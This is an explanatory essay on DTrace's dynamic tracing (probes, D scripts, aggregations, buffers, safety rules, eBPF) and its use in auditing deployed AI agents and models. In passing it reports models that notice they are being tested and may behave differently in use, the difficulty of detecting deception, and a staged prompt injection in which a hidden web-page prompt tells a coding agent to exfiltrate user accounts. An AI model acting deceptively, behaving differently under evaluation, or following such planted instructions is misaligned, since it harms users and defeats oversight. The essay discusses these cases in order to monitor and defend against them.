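# Dynamic tracing and the auditing of deployed AI systems: what DTrace's method offers and where neural networks differ from kernels

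## Tracing probes, language models and audits after release

Dynamic instrumentation means adding measurement code to running software, and later removing it, without restarting the software or changing its source. *Dynamic Instrumentation of Production Systems* (Cantrill, Shapiro and Leventhal, 2004) presented a well-known form of it, DTrace, as a new facility of Sun Microsystems' Solaris operating system. With DTrace, an operator could investigate a busy server while people kept using it, and then leave the server as it had been. Auditors of deployed AI systems have a similar need. The system cannot stop because users depend on it, and auditors often learn what to ask only after something has gone wrong.

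### Kernels, functions and measurement in production

The kernel is the program at the core of an operating system. It loads when the computer starts, stays in memory and controls the hardware. It divides processor time and memory among the other programs, and reads files and sends network data for them. An ordinary program can reach the disk only through the kernel, using a fixed set of operations called system calls.

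A tracing probe is a named point in running software, such as the entry to a function, where an operator can attach measurement code. A function is a named piece of code that does one job, and its arguments are the values that the calling code gives it. The kernel, like most software, consists largely of functions. The system call `write`, for example, takes three arguments: a number that stands for an open file, the place in memory where the data begins, and the size of the data in bytes. The programmers who wrote the function declared the meaning of each argument in the source code, so an engineer who finds 1,024 in the third position knows that some program tried to write 1,024 bytes.

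Building measurement into software from the start slows it down. In a blog post introducing DTrace, Cantrill worked through the simplest case, a function that checks on entry whether tracing is on. The check requires a load from memory, a comparison and a branch, which the processor executes on every call, even when tracing is off. One such check does little harm, but one in every function makes a system too slow to ship. Many developers therefore keep the checks in a debugging version and ship a faster version without them. When the shipped version has a problem, they try to reproduce it in a test laboratory, where, as Cantrill pointed out, they can reproduce only the symptoms. A team might load its test machine until it shows the same symptoms as the production machine, and correctly diagnose the test machine, while the production machine has a different and more serious problem.

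Running the debugging version in production means a restart, which Cantrill and colleagues regarded as an unacceptable lapse in service. They described a case from one of Sun's own servers, a sluggish machine in Colorado with about 170 users. An ordinary monitoring tool showed that its processors were interrupting one another unusually often. Using DTrace on the live machine, the engineers found that the programs that draw users' screens caused nearly all of these interruptions. They then found that those programs were constantly claiming and releasing memory for images, and traced this to a stock ticker. Six copies of the ticker were running, and each created and destroyed a resource-intensive graphics object a hundred times a second. Stopping all six cut the interruptions by 64 percent. The ticker did very little work itself but caused a great deal in other programs, so a tool that examined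 one program at a time would probably have missed it. The engineers could not have planned the measurements beforehand, since each depended on the result of the one before.

### How a language model answers a request

The audits discussed here concern AI systems built around a large language model. Most such models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the size and layout of a typical one, gpt-oss-120b, though that model is no longer new.

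Software first splits the text of a request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, in this case one of 201,088 entries. The model turns each token into a list of 2,880 numbers and works on that list in 36 successive layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this process in terms of a residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from the streams of the token itself and of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token's stream separately. Both add their results to the stream, so that its content after layer ℓ is, in the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

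$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score for every vocabulary entry, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, usually with some randomness.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer for a given token. Counting only the residual stream at the end of each layer, the larger gpt-oss model produces 36 × 2,880 = 103,680 numbers per token, or roughly 104 million for a thousand-token conversation. Unlike the third argument of `write`, none of these numbers has a declared meaning. Some newer models have more than one list per token at each layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes a residual stream that holds several in parallel.

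Unlike activations, a model's weights are set by training and stay fixed while the model is in service. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights but uses only about 5.1 billion for any one token, because each layer contains 128 alternative feed-forward blocks and a small router selects four of them. Answering a request changes none of the weights. The input and the resulting activations differ from one request to the next, so an auditor cannot learn how the model handled a particular request from a copy of the weights alone. The server keeps some values derived from the activations while a request is in progress and normally overwrites the rest.

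A forward pass is one run through all the layers. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) divides the handling of a request into two phases. In the prefill phase, the server processes all the prompt's tokens together and stores the values that later attention steps will need. In the decode phase, it generates the answer one token at a time, with a forward pass for each, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. *Inside vLLM* (Gordic), a guide to a widely used open-source serving program, describes one exception, speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Another exception is that vLLM can spread a very long prompt over several passes.

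All this runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. Each pass must read the weights from the GPU's memory, and reading them once for many requests is much more efficient than reading them once for each, so servers usually combine requests into batches. Under the usual method, continuous batching, a request can join or leave the batch after any pass, so one user's five-hundredth token may share a pass with another user's entire prompt. Gordic describes how vLLM joins these tokens into one long "super sequence" and uses position numbers and masks to restrict each request's attention to its own tokens.

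Batching complicates the measurement of such a system. A reading taken at one layer during a single pass covers many users' tokens, and only the server's records can show which values belong to which user. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) explains that one large prompt delays every request in the same pass, and slow measurement code inside the pass would presumably do the same. Some operators also run prefill and decode on separate groups of machines, so the activations for a single request arise in two places. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines the small differences in readings that can appear when the same model runs with a different batch size or numerical precision.

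Engineers call a routine that runs on a graphics processor a "kernel", but it is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. The term "GPU program" avoids the confusion.

### Three levels of a deployed system

When a user asks a coding assistant to tidy up a project, several kinds of software run, and it helps to divide them into three levels.

The agent and its host software form the outermost level. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task. It sends the model text, runs any commands in the output and returns the results to the model for the next step. The agent runs on a computer with an ordinary kernel, so when it deletes a file, it makes a system call with the file name as an argument.

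Below that is the serving software with its GPU programs. It splits text into tokens, queues requests, assembles batches and starts the work on the GPUs. At this level the same deletion appears as a numbered request that took part in hundreds of forward passes, alongside a changing set of other people's requests, and produced a sequence of tokens. Programmers wrote this software too, and its functions have names and arguments.

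At the innermost level, the activations, whatever in the model's computation led to the deletion consists of lists of numbers, one list for each token at each layer. Training produced the weights that generate these numbers, and no programmer chose what any single number should stand for.

### What an audit after release asks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in use. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), defines monitoring as any kind of measurement after deployment, a period that begins when a system goes into at least partial working operation. Auditing is narrower. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as making decisions and incidents available for reconstruction and examination, by independent parties where appropriate. An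 audit after release, then, reconstructs particular events from a system's real use, or measures how often something happened, and compares the result with a stated standard.

An audit's conclusion depends as much on the standard it applies as on the data it collects. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer answered that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Better measurement could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were using different definitions of fairness.

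Tests before release are useful, but they have limits that more testing does not remove. Rao and colleagues note that most take place in controlled settings, and that a model can respond differently to the same input at different times. They also note that some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. Vadlamani and colleagues add that people change how they use a system once they have it, and that a deployed product usually combines several models with other software that benchmarks do not test.

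One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" For example, a company may want to know which requests led its agent to alter files that nobody had asked it to touch. A test before release can estimate how often the agent does this on the tester's own tasks, but it can't identify the user requests that led to it after release. For that, an auditor needs a record of file changes on the host, a way to connect each change with the request behind it, and some account of what the user had asked for. Connecting changes with requests is likely to be the hard part, since the file change occurs on one machine and the model's output often comes from another.

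Or suppose the company asks how often the model's internal state indicated deception last week. The text of the conversations may not be enough to tell, because a deceptive answer can read exactly like an honest one. A rate measured in the laboratory is a doubtful substitute if the model can distinguish tests from real use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), monitoring after release draws mainly on data about how a model is integrated and used, data from the applications built on it, and reports of impacts and incidents. None of these is a record of what the model computed. Rao and colleagues likewise list identifying deceptive behaviour among the open challenges of monitoring. Unlike the question about files, this one also requires an instrument for detecting deception from activations, because no entry in an activation is marked as deception. Somebody has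 to build that instrument, and the weekly count will depend on how good it is.

The usual instrument is also called a probe. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations that outputs a score, such as how likely a request is to be harmful. It takes little extra compute, since the model already computes the activations. Such probes began as research tools and are now used in live products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed with its Gemini models. Their study concerned requests for help with cyberattacks rather than deception.

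A tracing probe is a point in a program, whereas an activation probe is a calculation on a model's activations. When a tracing probe at the entry to `write` fires, the program has certainly called `write`. A high score from an activation probe means that the activations resemble those of its training examples, and the resulting classification may be wrong. A tracing probe can mark the point where a server copies out its activations, and an activation probe can then score the copy.

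DTrace's method is to attach measurement code to a live system, filter out what is irrelevant, record the rest, name the points of measurement, keep measurements valid when the software changes, and control who may take them. The central question is which of these parts carry over to an AI system in use, at which of the three levels, and with what drawbacks. It includes whether an auditor's readings have a definite meaning.

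## How DTrace instruments a running system

DTrace has a framework inside the kernel, which filters and stores data, and a set of providers, each of which finds and instruments one family of probes. Cantrill and colleagues separated the two so that engineers could add new methods of instrumentation without changing the framework. They had written twelve providers by 2004. One covered the entry and return of kernel functions, another covered system calls, and a third supplied probes that fired at regular intervals instead of at a place in the code.

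### One tracing probe, from registration to removal

When the provider for function boundary tracing (FBT) loads, it looks for places it could instrument and registers a tracing probe for each. A tracing probe's name has four parts: the provider, the module (the part of the kernel that contains the function), the function, and the event, such as `entry` or `return`. For example, `fbt:ufs:ufs_mount:entry` is the tracing probe for entry to `ufs_mount`, the kernel function that makes a disk with the UFS file system available for use. Registration adds the tracing probe to a catalogue that an operator can list and select from, without changing the kernel's code. Even the smallest systems have some 30,000 entries in this catalogue.

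An operator enables a tracing probe by giving all or part of its name. A missing part matches anything, so `fbt:ufs::entry` selects the entry to every function in the UFS module. For each request, the framework creates a control block that holds the condition and actions the operator wants at that point. Because each operator has a separate control block, several can use the same tracing probe at once for different purposes. The framework calls the provider to change the running code only on the first request for a tracing probe.

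*The DTrace backend on Solaris for x86/x64*, a set of slides by the Sun engineer Hofmann, shows the machine code of `ufs_mount` before and after that change on x86, the processor family in most servers. The function's first instruction, which saves a register, is one byte long. DTrace overwrites that byte with a breakpoint instruction and leaves the rest of the function's opening unchanged. The breakpoint makes the processor jump from the function to one of the kernel's routines for exceptional events. In the source code of illumos, an open-source descendant of Solaris, the new byte is 0xcc, and the provider keeps the old byte with its entry for the probe.

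When the kernel next calls `ufs_mount`, the processor reaches the breakpoint. The handler looks up the tracing probe by the breakpoint's address and passes control to DTrace, which carries out the operator's actions. The handler then emulates the instruction that the breakpoint replaced, and the function continues from its second instruction. This method works well at function boundaries because compilers begin and end most functions in much the same way, so the handler in Hofmann's slides has to emulate only four kinds of instruction.

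DTrace also avoids losing events by imitating the instruction. DProbes, an earlier tool from IBM, put the original instruction back and executed it in place, so a second processor reaching the same spot at that moment could pass without leaving a record.

On SPARC, Sun's own processor family, the FBT provider replaces an instruction with a jump to a short piece of code called a trampoline. The trampoline prepares the function's arguments, passes control to DTrace, executes the replaced instruction and jumps back. An earlier research tool, Kerninst, used a similar mechanism and could instrument almost any instruction in the kernel. But its users could also choose code that runs in a delicate processor state, and instrumenting that code crashed the machine. FBT instead instruments only function entries and returns, and never code that runs in such a state.

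The provider disables the tracing probe by writing the saved byte back. In Hofmann's listing, the enabling and disabling routines are loops that differ only in the byte they write. They need to loop because a function can return from several places, and FBT groups all of them under one `return` tracing probe.

All this serves a requirement that Cantrill and colleagues set for any tool on a production system, zero probe effect when disabled. Probe effect is any change that instrumentation causes in the system it measures, in speed or in output. FBT provides more than 25,000 tracing probes, and a permanent check at each one would slow the kernel even when tracing was off. With patching, the processor executes the compiler's own instructions until someone enables a tracing probe, and afterwards only the functions under observation slow down. An enabled tracing probe has one other effect, which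 Oracle's *fbt Provider* (2018) mentions: the kernel cannot unload the module that contains it. (Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and has maintained DTrace since.)

DTrace instruments ordinary programs in much the same way, through a provider that attaches to one process (a running copy of a program). *DTrace pid Provider* (2011), by the performance engineer Brendan Gregg, lists 6,783 function entries available to trace in one process of bash, a command-line shell. Gregg had not restarted the shell or built a special version of it. He advises against enabling all the entries at once because the amount of data would be overwhelming and the program would slow down. DTrace uses breakpoints in ordinary programs even where a jump would be faster. Cantrill and colleagues accepted the slower method because it let one script follow a request from a program into the kernel and back.

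### Function boundaries and declared tracing probes

An FBT probe supplies a function's arguments along with the types that the kernel's programmers declared for them. These types let a script follow pointers from the arguments to other data in the kernel. Oracle's guide gives the example of `putnext`, a kernel function that passes messages along a chain of modules. Its first argument is the memory address of a queue. The queue points to a second structure, which points to a third, which contains a module's name. A single line of D follows these pointers and counts the calls by module. On the machine in the example, the mouse driver had the most calls, with 726.

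The line is useful only to someone who already knows how those structures fit together. For this reason, Oracle recommends FBT mainly to kernel developers. It also labels the function names "Private", which means they may change without notice.

Coverage also has gaps. On x86, FBT cannot instrument a function that lacks the usual opening sequence, and a compiler can merge a small function into its caller, which leaves no boundary to instrument. When a function ends by calling another, the compiler may let the second reuse the first one's stack frame, so the first appears to return before the second begins. On SPARC, the kernel function `dup` ends in such a call to `fcntl`, so a script that recorded everything between the entry and return of `dup` would miss `fcntl` and whatever it called. Even in a kernel, then, DTrace instruments the function boundaries of the compiled code, which do not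 always match those in the source.

A statically declared tracing probe marks an event that a programmer thought worth naming, wherever in a function it happens. The programmer has to write the probe into the source, which would normally add the overhead of a permanent check, but Solaris avoids nearly all of that overhead. The programmer writes a call to a nonexistent function whose name begins with `__dtrace_probe_`. When the kernel loads the code, its linker, the component that connects calls to functions, overwrites the call with instructions that do nothing and records the probe's name and location. DTrace patches that location when the tracing probe is enabled.

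A small overhead remains because the compiler prepared for a real call and may have arranged the surrounding code less efficiently. Sun's engineers therefore placed the probes next to existing calls, where the compiler had to make the same preparations anyway. After adding more than 150 of them to Solaris, they could not measure any difference in performance, even with tests designed to reveal one.

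There are far fewer declared tracing probes than the 25,000 from FBT, but they need much less explanation. To learn when one thread (a single line of execution within a program) wakes another, an operator can enable the declared probe `wakeup`. Without it, the operator would need to know that the kernel wakes threads in the function `sleepq_unlink`.

### The D language

Operators write their requests in D, a small language modelled on C. A D program is a list of clauses. Each one names some tracing probes, may give a predicate between slashes, and lists actions in braces. A predicate is a condition that DTrace checks when a tracing probe fires, and it decides whether the actions run. The following script measures how long `sshd`, the program that handles remote logins, spends in the `write` system call:

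```
syscall::write:entry
/execname == "sshd"/              /* predicate: only this program */
{
    self->start = timestamp;      /* thread-local variable */
}

syscall::write:return
/self->start/                     /* only if a start time exists */
{
    @times[pid] = quantize(timestamp - self->start);  /* aggregation */
    self->start = 0;
}
```

The first clause runs when any program enters `write`, and its predicate discards every program except `sshd`. For `sshd`, the clause stores the time, in nanoseconds, in `self->start`. The prefix `self->` marks a thread-local variable. Each thread has its own copy, so two threads writing at the same moment don't overwrite each other's start times. The second clause runs when `write` returns. Its predicate passes only if the thread has a start time, which excludes other programs and calls already under way when the script began. The clause then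 adds the elapsed time to that process's histogram and clears the variable.

D has no `if` statement or loop. A script only describes reactions, and the order in which they run depends on what the system does.

When a probe fires, DTrace disables interrupts on the processor where it fired, so that no other code can run there in the meantime. It checks each control block's predicate in turn and carries out the block's actions if the predicate holds. Then it turns interrupts back on and the kernel resumes. DTrace never waits for anything and calls no other part of the kernel, so operators can use it to trace the scheduler and the locking code. A tool that depended on either could halt the machine when tracing it.

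### Summarising data where it arises

In the script above, the line that begins with `@` stores no individual times. It is an aggregation, which summarises data where it arises so that DTrace need not keep the raw records. Cantrill and colleagues allow this for any function *f* with the property

$$f\bigl(f(x_0) \cup f(x_1) \cup \dots \cup f(x_n)\bigr) = f(x_0 \cup x_1 \cup \dots \cup x_n)$$

Here each *x* is a batch of data, such as everything one processor has recorded. Applying the function to each batch, and then to the results, must give the same answer as applying it once to all the data.

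Suppose three processors record the values (1, 8, 9), (2, 8, 9) and (3, 4, 5). The maxima are 9, 9 and 5, and the largest of these is also the maximum of all nine values. Counting works too if each event is treated as a 1 and a count as a sum of ones, so that the three counts of 3 add up to 9. Read literally, the formula would instead count the three partial results and give 3. The median cannot be combined this way. The three medians are 8, 8 and 4, whose median is 8, but the median of all nine values is 5. No rule could reliably calculate the overall median from the three medians alone, because they do not contain enough information about the other values.

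The property has two benefits. DTrace can fold each new value into a running result and then discard it, so the memory it needs does not grow with the number of events. Each processor can also keep its own running result, and DTrace combines them only when the operator wants to see the total. Processors therefore do not compete to update a shared counter, and such competition could slow down the activity under study on a busy machine.

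A histogram is a set of counts, so it also has the property, and it partly makes up for the exclusion of the median. In one example, Cantrill and colleagues plotted the sizes of the writes that `sshd` made to one file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to an open file. Of 226 writes, 199 were between 1,024 and 2,047 bytes, so the median must lie in that range, even though DTrace did not keep the individual sizes.

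An aggregation keeps only the summary that its author chose in advance, so nobody can later recover the order of those 226 writes or the contents of the one small write.

### Deciding later what to keep

A predicate helps only if it is possible to tell, when the probe fires, whether the event matters. Often that becomes clear only later. Suppose a system call fails occasionally, and an engineer wants to see the path through the kernel that led to the failure. When the call begins, it looks the same as a successful one. The older solution was to record every call in full and search the records afterwards, which could mean storing an enormous amount of data for a handful of failures.

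DTrace offers speculative tracing, in which a script can open a temporary buffer when a system call begins and record each kernel function into it. When the call returns, the script either commits the buffer to the permanent record or discards it. Cantrill and colleagues demonstrated this on `ioctl`, a system call that sends commands to devices. Their script matched 27,778 tracing probes but printed only failing calls. It caught one from the program that obtains a machine's network address. The output listed each function in order and showed the error code changing from 0 to 25 inside the function `set_errno`.

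Auditors of AI agents often face the same order of events, since the early steps of a task may become interesting only when the agent deletes the wrong file at the end.

### Buffers and missing records

DTrace keeps two buffers on every processor for each user, and writes to one while the other is free for reading. When the user's program collects data from a processor, DTrace briefly disables interrupts on that processor, swaps the buffers, and copies out the one it had been writing to. Recording and swapping both need that processor with interrupts disabled, so they can't overlap, and the program never reads a half-written record.

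If events arrive faster than the program collects them, a buffer fills up. DTrace then skips new records instead of making the kernel wait, because waiting would let the measurement stall the system. It counts the skipped records and reports them to the user as drops. Users can reduce drops by making the buffer larger or reading it more often.

An operator who finds no record of an event, and no drops, can conclude that the event did not occur at the enabled probes while the script's conditions held. With forty drops, the operator cannot conclude this, because DTrace reports how many records are missing but not what they contained. Some earlier tools gave no such warning. According to Cantrill and colleagues, the tracing system of K42, a research kernel, could corrupt its data without any sign.

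### Safety rules

DTrace runs an operator's code inside the kernel, where a mistake could normally stop the whole machine. Cantrill and colleagues therefore required DTrace to be "absolutely safe", even for a careless user. The D compiler translates each script into a simple instruction set called DIF. To avoid relying on the compiler for safety, the kernel checks these instructions as it loads them, then interprets them one at a time instead of running them directly on the processor.

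When DTrace loads a program, it rejects invalid instructions and references to registers or variables that do not exist. It also allows only forward branches, so every program must reach its end and a script cannot trap a processor in an endless loop. This is why D has no loops. DProbes instead allowed loops and cut them off after a user-set number of jumps. Sun's engineers conceded that DTrace's rule might seem draconian, but they had not found it a serious limitation in practice.

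Other errors can appear only while the script runs. The interpreter prevents division by zero and any read from a memory address that belongs to a hardware device, because such a read can change what the device does. DTrace cannot safely check in advance whether an address has memory behind it, so it attempts the read. If the processor raises a fault, the kernel's fault handler detects that DTrace caused it, sets a marker and skips the instruction. DTrace then abandons that control block and reports the error to the operator.

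Finally, ordinary actions cannot write to kernel memory or change the processor's registers. A few actions, called destructive actions, do alter the system, for instance by stopping a process. Only users with sufficient privileges can use them, and an administrator can turn them off altogether. Oracle has since added one that makes a kernel function return an incorrect value, so that engineers can study how software handles errors. In Oracle's demonstration, a program that repeatedly requested its own process ID received 77777777 one time out of five. The action works only on functions that the kernel lists as suitable, and only if the operator has explicitly permitted destructive actions.

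DTrace's default of refusing destructive actions has proved useful for an unforeseen purpose, running scripts that language models write. An engineer at Oracle had a model write a script to draw a histogram, and DTrace refused to run it because it contained a destructive action, a command to start another program. The model then supplied a harmless version. Models also sometimes use tracing probes that do not exist. DTrace's safety rules do not prevent this mistake, but they make it harmless.

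These rules protect the running system from the tracing script, but they don't ensure that the script measures what its author intended. A safe script with a badly chosen predicate will select the wrong events and still produce an orderly table.

### From cross-calls to a stock ticker

The processors in the slow Colorado server were interrupting each other with cross-calls, which are requests from one processor for another to run a function. The monitoring tool `mpstat` showed the rate of cross-calls for each processor but could not show which program caused them.

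One of DTrace's providers has probes everywhere the kernel updates the counters behind `mpstat`. The engineers enabled `xcalls`, the probe for the cross-call counter, and counted cross-calls by program name. Almost all of them, apart from the kernel's own, came from `Xsun`, the program that draws a user's screen. Every user had a copy, so `Xsun` would be expected to do a large share of the work, but it was not clear why drawing should involve cross-calls.

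The next script stored the name of each system call in a thread-local variable as `Xsun` entered it. Whenever the `xcalls` probe fired, the script added to the count for the stored name. Nearly every cross-call occurred during `munmap`, which returns a region of memory to the system. This made sense because each processor caches the locations of memory regions, and when a program releases a region, the other processors have to discard their cached entries for it. But the rate was surprising, with thousands of `munmap` calls a second across the machine.

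A program that releases memory so often must also keep acquiring it, so the engineers counted calls to `mmap`, the opposite operation, by process and by file descriptor. Six copies of `Xsun` had made between 1,684 and 1,948 calls each, while the next busiest process had made 68. All six copies used file descriptor 4, which the engineers identified with an ordinary tool as `/dev/zero`, a standard source of zero-filled memory.

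To find out what the memory was for, they counted by stack trace, which lists the functions in progress at a given moment, each called by the next. Every trace was identical and included `ProcCreatePixmap` and `cfb32CreatePixmap`. A pixmap is an image held in memory, so some application was making `Xsun` create and destroy images continually.

Identifying that application meant assuming that the program `Xsun` woke just after an `mmap` call was the one for which it had needed the memory. `Xsun` handles one request at a time. It waits for a request, processes it, and wakes the application that sent it. The script set a flag in a thread-local variable when `Xsun` called `mmap`, cleared it when `Xsun` went back to waiting, and counted how often `Xsun` woke each program while the flag was set. The application was almost certainly `gtik2_applet2`, which had 6,399 wake-ups, compared with 549 for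 the next program.

This was the stock ticker, and a last count by stack trace showed that the object it kept creating and destroying was a graphics context, a bundle of drawing settings. Stopping the six copies cut cross-calls by 64 percent. The processors spent 27 percent less time in the kernel and 37 percent less in ordinary programs, and their idle time rose by 15 percent. The kernel also had to take a processor away from a running program 35 percent less often. Stopping the copies also tested the diagnosis, including the assumption about wake-ups, because stopping a program that wasn't causing the problem would have changed little.

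Every step depended on a readable name: `xcalls`, `Xsun`, `munmap`, `/dev/zero`, `CreatePixmap`, `gtik2_applet2`. Programmers had chosen these names, mostly years earlier and for other purposes. DTrace could have counted just as accurately by numerical address, and the engineers would still have seen that six processes stood out. But an address in place of `CreatePixmap` would not have suggested images, so they would have had no reason to look for an application requesting them. The engineers used the counts to narrow the search and the names to decide what to investigate next. In a neural network, it is just as easy to count how often some position in an activation exceeds a threshold, but the count comes with no such name.

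### From DTrace to eBPF

Dynamic instrumentation predates DTrace. In *DTrace for Linux 2016*, Gregg (2016) credits Barton Miller, Jeffrey Hollingsworth and Jon Cargille with inventing it in a 1994 paper, and Kerninst with showing its value in a kernel. He considers DTrace the turning point because it was safe enough for Sun to ship as a standard part of Solaris.

Linux was slower to gain comparable tools. Its kprobes mechanism, which came from IBM's DProbes, could place breakpoints in the kernel, but as late as 2014 the tools built into Linux could not run an operator's own program at those points. Engineers who wanted a particular histogram usually had to export the raw events and process them afterwards. Gregg joined Netflix that year after working with DTrace for a long time, and found some routine tasks impossible on Linux.

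The missing part came from networking. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF) ran small filter programs on network traffic inside the kernel. Alexei Starovoitov led the development of a much more capable version, eBPF, which Linux first used to redirect network packets and later to trace the kernel. eBPF now runs small checked programs at points inside the Linux kernel. Gregg describes it as a set of enhancements to the packet filter, but *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) calls that a common misconception and says eBPF's designers borrowed only the familiar name.

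An eBPF program passes through stages that resemble DTrace's. An ordinary program first loads it into the kernel through a system call. The kernel's verifier then inspects it and is supposed to reject anything that could harm the kernel. Next, the eBPF program attaches to a chosen point and runs whenever the kernel reaches that point. It exchanges data with ordinary programs through tables called maps, which both can read. Maps serve the same purpose as D's variables and aggregations, and the conditions that D puts in a predicate become part of the program itself. In 2016, Gregg judged that Linux 4.9 had raw capabilities similar to DTrace's. Gregg also warned that a determined user might still find a way to hang the kernel.

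Unlike DTrace in its default mode, eBPF is no longer mainly a tool for observation. *shirudo* (Borkmann and Fastabend, 2026) proposes using it to apply security fixes to machines that cannot restart soon. AI agents would write the fixes under an operator's supervision.

On Linux, DTrace now runs on eBPF. According to Oracle's *DTrace on Linux* (2026), the Linux version began in 2011 and for years required special additions to the kernel. eBPF did not exist when that work started, according to Oracle's *About DTrace*. In a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Van Hees (2018), an Oracle engineer, proposed rebuilding DTrace on eBPF, and the first such release followed in 2020. Loh (2026), announcing version 2.0.5, describes the eBPF version as close to matching the older one, with aggregations, speculative tracing and drop counts in place. DTrace now translates D directly into eBPF programs,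 so a script must also satisfy the Linux verifier. DTrace also offers probes with stable meanings for events such as opening a network connection. Linux Plumbers Conference's *Tooling for semantic probing based on BPF and kernel tracing* (2024) describes how DTrace assembles these probes from kernel details that differ between releases.

The same version fixed a performance problem. Programs share a single copy of common code, such as the standard C library, and DTrace used to place its breakpoint in that copy. Even if an operator wanted to trace only one process, the breakpoint fired in every process that ran that code, and the script then discarded the unwanted events. Oracle measured slowdowns of up to about ten times compared with a probe confined to one process. Version 2.0.5 gives the traced process its own copy of the memory page that contains the breakpoint, so the other processes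 run the original code.

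## Tracing the agent, the serving software and the GPU

An AI agent runs on an ordinary kernel, so an engineer can trace it with DTrace or an eBPF tool as easily as they can trace `sshd`. However, system calls alone do not show the messages between the agent and the model. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that records both the system calls and the messages.

### Joining an agent's traffic to its system calls

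Most earlier tools recorded either an agent's prompts and tool calls or the system calls that programs made. A framework for building agents can log each prompt and tool call, but if the agent runs a shell command, the log does not cover the programs that the command starts. Security monitors record system calls from every program, but in their output an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. Agent frameworks also change often, which breaks tools that depend on their internals. AgentSight therefore traces the agent at the network and the kernel, whose interfaces change much more slowly.

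Agents encrypt their traffic with the model, so a copy of the network packets would be unreadable. AgentSight instead attaches eBPF programs to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, two functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. The agent passes plain text to `SSL_write` for encryption and gets decrypted text back from `SSL_read`, so AgentSight can copy both prompts and answers in readable form. Answers often arrive in many small pieces, which AgentSight reassembles. This requires no change to the agent, but an agent with its own encryption code would need probes in that code.

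Another eBPF program records new processes and system calls such as `openat2`, which opens a file, `connect`, which opens a network connection, and `execve`, which runs a program. Most such calls on a busy machine have nothing to do with the agent, so AgentSight builds a family tree of processes starting from the agent. It discards events from all other processes before they leave the kernel, as a predicate in D would. A fixed list of program names would be a poor filter because nobody knows in advance whether the agent will use `git` or `curl`.

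AgentSight then uses three clues to connect system calls with the model's responses. The process tree shows which processes descend from the agent. If an action follows a response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, the response may have led to it. A file name, web address or command in the response may also reappear as an argument to a system call. A second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, reads the combined log and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

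Zheng and colleagues overstate the case when they write that these clues together "definitively establish causal relationships". A build that the agent started minutes earlier may open a file just after an unrelated response, and the timing would then wrongly suggest that the response led to the file being opened.

AgentSight was tested on three cases. In the first, a coding agent had to download and build a C project. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt telling the agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, as a supposed build step. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model reported an attack with high confidence because the actions did not fit the agent's stated goal. In the second case, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model recognised the loop.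 In the third, six coding agents worked on one project, and the trace showed that some repeatedly waited for files that others had locked. The cases show that AgentSight can expose such problems, but a single staged attack is little evidence of how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

AgentSight slowed the coding agent Claude Code by an average of 2.9 percent. The slowdown was 3.4 percent for studying a code repository, 4.9 percent for writing code and 0.4 percent for compiling. These figures are rough, since each task was run three times with the tool and three times without. The difference in the code-writing task was only 1.1 seconds, and a remote model's response time can easily vary by that much.

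### Following a file from one process to another

A family tree of processes is not enough when work passes through a file. An agent might write a file that an unrelated program reads an hour later. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, address this by putting a mark on the agent's process and spreading it by four rules:

1. A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
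2. A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
3. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
4. When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

Agent-Warden applies its file rules only after an operation succeeds, so a refused write marks nothing. It attaches the mark to the inode, the kernel's internal record of the file, rather than to the file's name, so the mark survives renaming.

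In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. A monitoring script, already running on the machine independently of the agent, then read the renamed file and wrote to its own log. Cui and colleagues compared Agent-Warden with Langfuse, a tool that collects only the records an application sends it. Langfuse recorded the agent's prompts and model calls but did not link the agent to the monitoring script. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs, which covered two of its versions on two types of processor. In a separate test with rapid bursts of file and process activity, it increased running time by 0.2 to 3.5 percent. Because the researchers had scripted the chain in advance, the 120 runs show that Agent-Warden's rules work as designed, but not how many links they would find, or wrongly add, in an agent's everyday work.

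Some wrong links are likely. The fourth rule marks a parent even if it never used anything its child produced. If the original parent has already ended, the mark may go to `systemd`, the process that starts most other services on many Linux machines. By the first rule, everything `systemd` started afterwards would presumably inherit the mark, making it nearly meaningless. Cui and colleagues accepted extra links to lose fewer real ones. This suits an investigation, where a person can check a doubtful link but cannot follow one that the tool never recorded. Agent-Warden still misses data that moves through pipes, network connections or memory-mapped files, and its marks disappear when the machine restarts.

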